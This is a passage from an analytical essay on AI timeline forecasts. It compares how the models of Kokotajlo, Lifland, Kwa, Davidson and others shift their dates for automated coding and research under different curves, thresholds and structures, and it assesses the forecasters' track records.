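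Older domains can change the dates much more, depending on how the forecaster applies their pace of progress. With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, AI takes about 18 months to get from median to top research taste. Chess programs took 25 years to get from strong club player to the top, and using that figure instead would delay SAR by more than 23 years.

However, hardware doubled only about 13 times in those 25 years. If better software contributed as many doublings, effective compute doubled 26 times. At the 36-fold annual growth that the AI Futures Project's figures imply, 13 doublings take 2.5 years and 26 take 5. Using the chess record therefore delays the forecast date of SAR by 1 to 3.5 years when progress is measured against effective compute. The choice of reference domain matters much less to a forecaster who believes that compute drives progress.

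### Changing the curve

In December 2025, Kokotajlo tested how the shape of the curve affects the date of AC. His own settings, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before, gave about 2029. A plain exponential, with every other input unchanged, gave 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, to match the recent trend, the plain exponential gave 2030, only about a year later than his own settings.

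He doubted that he should have left the other inputs unchanged. Someone who expects steady growth probably also interprets a long time horizon differently, and might require a different horizon for AC.

Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's simpler timelines model, reported an even larger effect. One input to the AI Futures Model sets how much longer or shorter each doubling is than the last, and Kwa found that changing it could move AC from 2028 to 2049. The late date comes from a constant doubling time, the same assumption that gave Kokotajlo 2034. Kwa's date is later partly because the median requirement he was discussing for AC was a horizon of 125 years, while Kokotajlo required three years. The higher requirement adds more than five doublings, in a period when compute and hiring grow slowly in the model. If each doubling is shorter than the last, these extra doublings take little time, so the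 higher requirement has little effect on the date.

Kwa thought that evidence on uplift could rule out the latest dates. If AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, and the share follows an S-shaped curve, it would reach 95% before about 2045, at a horizon of 14 years, well short of 125. One of the AI Futures Model's developers replied that nobody had good enough data on uplift or the shape of the curve to support this, but agreed that uplift might become the better guide by the end of 2026.

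### Changing the threshold

Soon after Davidson released his takeoff model in 2023, Kokotajlo ran it with different inputs. He set the training requirement for AGI at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about three million times less than Davidson's 10³⁶. He also reduced the gap between 20% and full automation from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, and doubled the model's returns to software research.

| | Davidson's settings | Kokotajlo's settings |
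|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | 10³⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Effective FLOP gap | 10,000-fold | Hundredfold |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Outcome | AGI in about 2040 | Runaway growth in mid-2028 |

The twelve-year difference comes entirely from the inputs, since the model's structure stayed the same. Most of it probably comes from the training requirement. When Davidson lowered that requirement to 10³¹ in his own simulations, the median date moved nine years earlier.

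With Kokotajlo's settings, AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. Three years later, Kwa guessed that the true share in January 2026 was between 25% and 50%. If Kwa's guess is right, Kokotajlo's forecast for 2026 was about right, but this doesn't support using the brain as a reference domain, because Kokotajlo had replaced the brain-based requirement with a much lower one.

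The choice of threshold also changes the date. In Kwa's model, the share of research that AI can automate approaches 100% but never reaches it, so he chose a cut-off of 99%. In a rough calculation using the middle of his ranges, AI could automate 37.5% of the work at the start of 2026, or 0.6 tasks for each one left to people. Software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, which together multiply that ratio by about 2.5 a year. If this pace continued, AI would reach 90% in early 2029, 99% in late 2031 and 99.9% in early 2034. Each tenfold cut in the work left to people takes a little over two and a half years, and nobody knows how small that remainder must be before a company could do without its researchers.

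Smaller changes to a threshold often move the forecast date less than changes to the rate. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his horizon requirement for AC, which moved his date about six months earlier. The AI Futures Project reported that he also cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to four in the same update. His old threshold of three years was roughly 11 doublings away from the best models of the time, so at a constant pace, the faster rate moved the date about 17 months earlier.

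### Changing the structure

With every input at its median, the April 2025 time-horizon method put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 put it in December 2031. Both extrapolate the time horizon and assume accelerating growth, so neither the domain nor the general shape of the curve explains the difference of nearly five years. The AI Futures Project broke the change down as follows.

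| Change | Delay | Type of choice |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mainly for the time-horizon trend | About 1 year | Curve and threshold |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years | Structure |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | About 1 year | Inputs |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | About 1 year | Structure |

About three of the five years come from changes to the model's structure. The older model assumed that research never got harder, so permanently doubling research speed would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. It also overestimated how much early AI would speed up research, partly because of the mistake in the code. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that improvements to its modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

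Kwa built a model with eight inputs to see whether the detail of the AI Futures Model, which has 33, was necessary. He left out the time horizon and used rough estimates of how much research AI could already automate. He also made three deliberately cautious assumptions: capabilities do not grow superexponentially, AI never automates everything, and work on one task can't replace work on another. His median date for 99% automation was 2032.

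The two inputs that mattered most in Kwa's sensitivity analysis were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and the increase in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation. Setting the first near the pessimistic end of its range moved the median only to 2034. The second had to exceed 37-fold before the date passed 2036. How credit was divided between labour and compute had little effect, because both were growing fast. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

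The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, based it on the AI Futures Model, and took its inputs from educated guesses in other models and from asking around, so agreement between the two models is not independent confirmation. The AI Futures Model's developer found Kwa's model implausibly confident of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa replied that he was more uncertain than its output.

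### The forecasts side by side

The last column of the table shows which input is most likely to change the result.

| Forecast | Published | Reference domain | Quantity forecast | Result | Most important input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Human brain | AI with the impact of the Industrial Revolution | 2050 | Training compute required |
| Davidson | 2023 | Human brain | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | About 2040 | Training compute required |
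| Lifland, first method | April 2025 | Time horizon | SC | August 2027 | Whether doublings get shorter |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | December 2025 | Time horizon | AC | Late 2030 | Whether doublings get shorter |
| AI Futures Project, revenue | December 2025 | AI companies' revenue | Revenue of $100 trillion a year | End of 2031 | Growth rate |
| Kwa | February 2026 | Share of research already automated | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 | How fast compute brings automation |
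| Kokotajlo, simple uplift model | August 2026 | Coding uplift | AC | May 2028 | Uplift today |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Mainly acceleration at Anthropic | SAR | February 2027 to mid-2028 | Whether acceleration compounds |
| AI Futures Project, taste slopes | August 2026 | AI's progress through the human range | Time from median to top research taste | 12–16 months | Growth of effective compute |
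| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | Computer vision | Pace once AI does the research | 60% chance of over three years' progress in one | Initial speed-up |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Electricity and computers | Productivity growth | 0.8–1.3 points a year | Which past boom to copy |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Early experiments with AI at work | Productivity gain | 0.66% over ten years | Share of tasks affected |

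The economic forecasts in the last two rows cannot be converted into dates. Acemoglu's 0.66%, which leaves out future improvements in AI, is compatible with automated research in 2028 or in 2050. The dates in the other rows are directly comparable only where the milestone is the same. The two forecasts for AC are May 2028 and late 2030, but they also come from different people and were published eight months apart.

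Even in the simplest model, the estimate of AI's current uplift can change the forecast date more than the choice of domain does. Kokotajlo assumed in August that AI was doubling coding speed. In November Cotra cited informal reports from Anthropic's staff of about a 12-fold uplift from its internal models. Changing only the starting value in the simple uplift model from 2 to 12 puts AC four months away instead of 21. The reported figure is probably too high, and it covers researchers' work in general rather than coding alone.

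### What the track records show

The brain has been used as a reference domain the longest, and forecasts based on it span forty years, from Moravec's 2010 to Cotra's 2050. Only Moravec's first date has passed, and it was wrong. Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts look accurate today mainly because other forecasters have moved toward them. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander called Cotra's date twenty years too late, but AGI had not arrived, so he too was comparing the date with current expectations.

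*AI 2027* made enough short-term predictions to allow a better test. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared each prediction with what happened and calculated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means that reality kept up. They put the pace for 2025 at roughly 0.65. Later data raised this to about 0.75, and by August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 0.7 to 0.9.

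The score depends heavily on what the forecasters counted. Averaging by type of prediction, which Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred, gave between 0.58 and 0.66, while counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. For the time horizon alone, the same measurements scored 1.04 against a typical run of the April 2025 model and 0.66 against the curve on the graph the forecasters had shared, which contained an error and was too steep.

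Forecasts in other candidate domains missed in opposite directions. The scenario had scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In a broader survey, forecasters also overestimated the benchmark score, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue about twofold. Someone updating their dates in early 2026 would therefore have moved them later if they relied on the benchmark and earlier if they relied on revenue.

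The table shows how the forecasters have revised their own median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. It draws on the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies the shift of about 1.5 years that the project announced in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest on record | 2070 (in 2018) | 2060 (in 2021) |
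| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both medians moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, although the forecasters relied largely on the time horizon throughout. Lifland attributed his 2025 changes to corrections to the forecasting model, METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down, and early results from the new model. The April 2026 changes were due more to events, mainly faster growth in the time horizon and the usefulness of new coding agents. A revised date may therefore reflect a corrected error in the forecasting model rather than new evidence about AI.

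Some newspapers made the 2025 revisions look larger than they were by comparing the new medians with 2027, the year used in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had used that year because they considered it the single most likely one, but their medians were somewhat later. For Kokotajlo, the comparison made a delay of about two and a half years look like almost four.

### Why these records say little about the domain

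Benchmark predictions test a forecast's rate of progress but not its threshold. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But two forecasters can predict the same scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and the start-up Mechanize, who disagree about how well benchmarks track progress toward human-level AI, so no benchmark result in 2025 could have shown which of them had the better date.

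The predictions also overlap. If a new training method raises ten benchmark scores at once, a forecaster who expected all ten increases has been right about only one thing. The same few people made most of the predictions in *AI 2027*, chose how to grade them and then used the grades in their next forecast. Their success would be some evidence of good judgement, but it would not show how much was due to that judgement and how much to the series they chose to extrapolate.

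Reference domains are even harder to test when their forecasts agree, because outcomes can rank them only if the forecasts clearly differ. Kokotajlo's three series all put AC at about the same time, so all three will be right if AC arrives then and wrong if it arrives in 2035.

Forecasters also cannot easily test their models against older data. Kwa wanted to test his model on the years before 2026, but concluded that this was probably not feasible because the model's main effect is AI's automation of research, and AI automated very little research before 2025. Even the surprising acceleration of November 2026 did not help much, because Lifland and colleagues could not establish whether their model failed to predict it because of its inputs or its structure.
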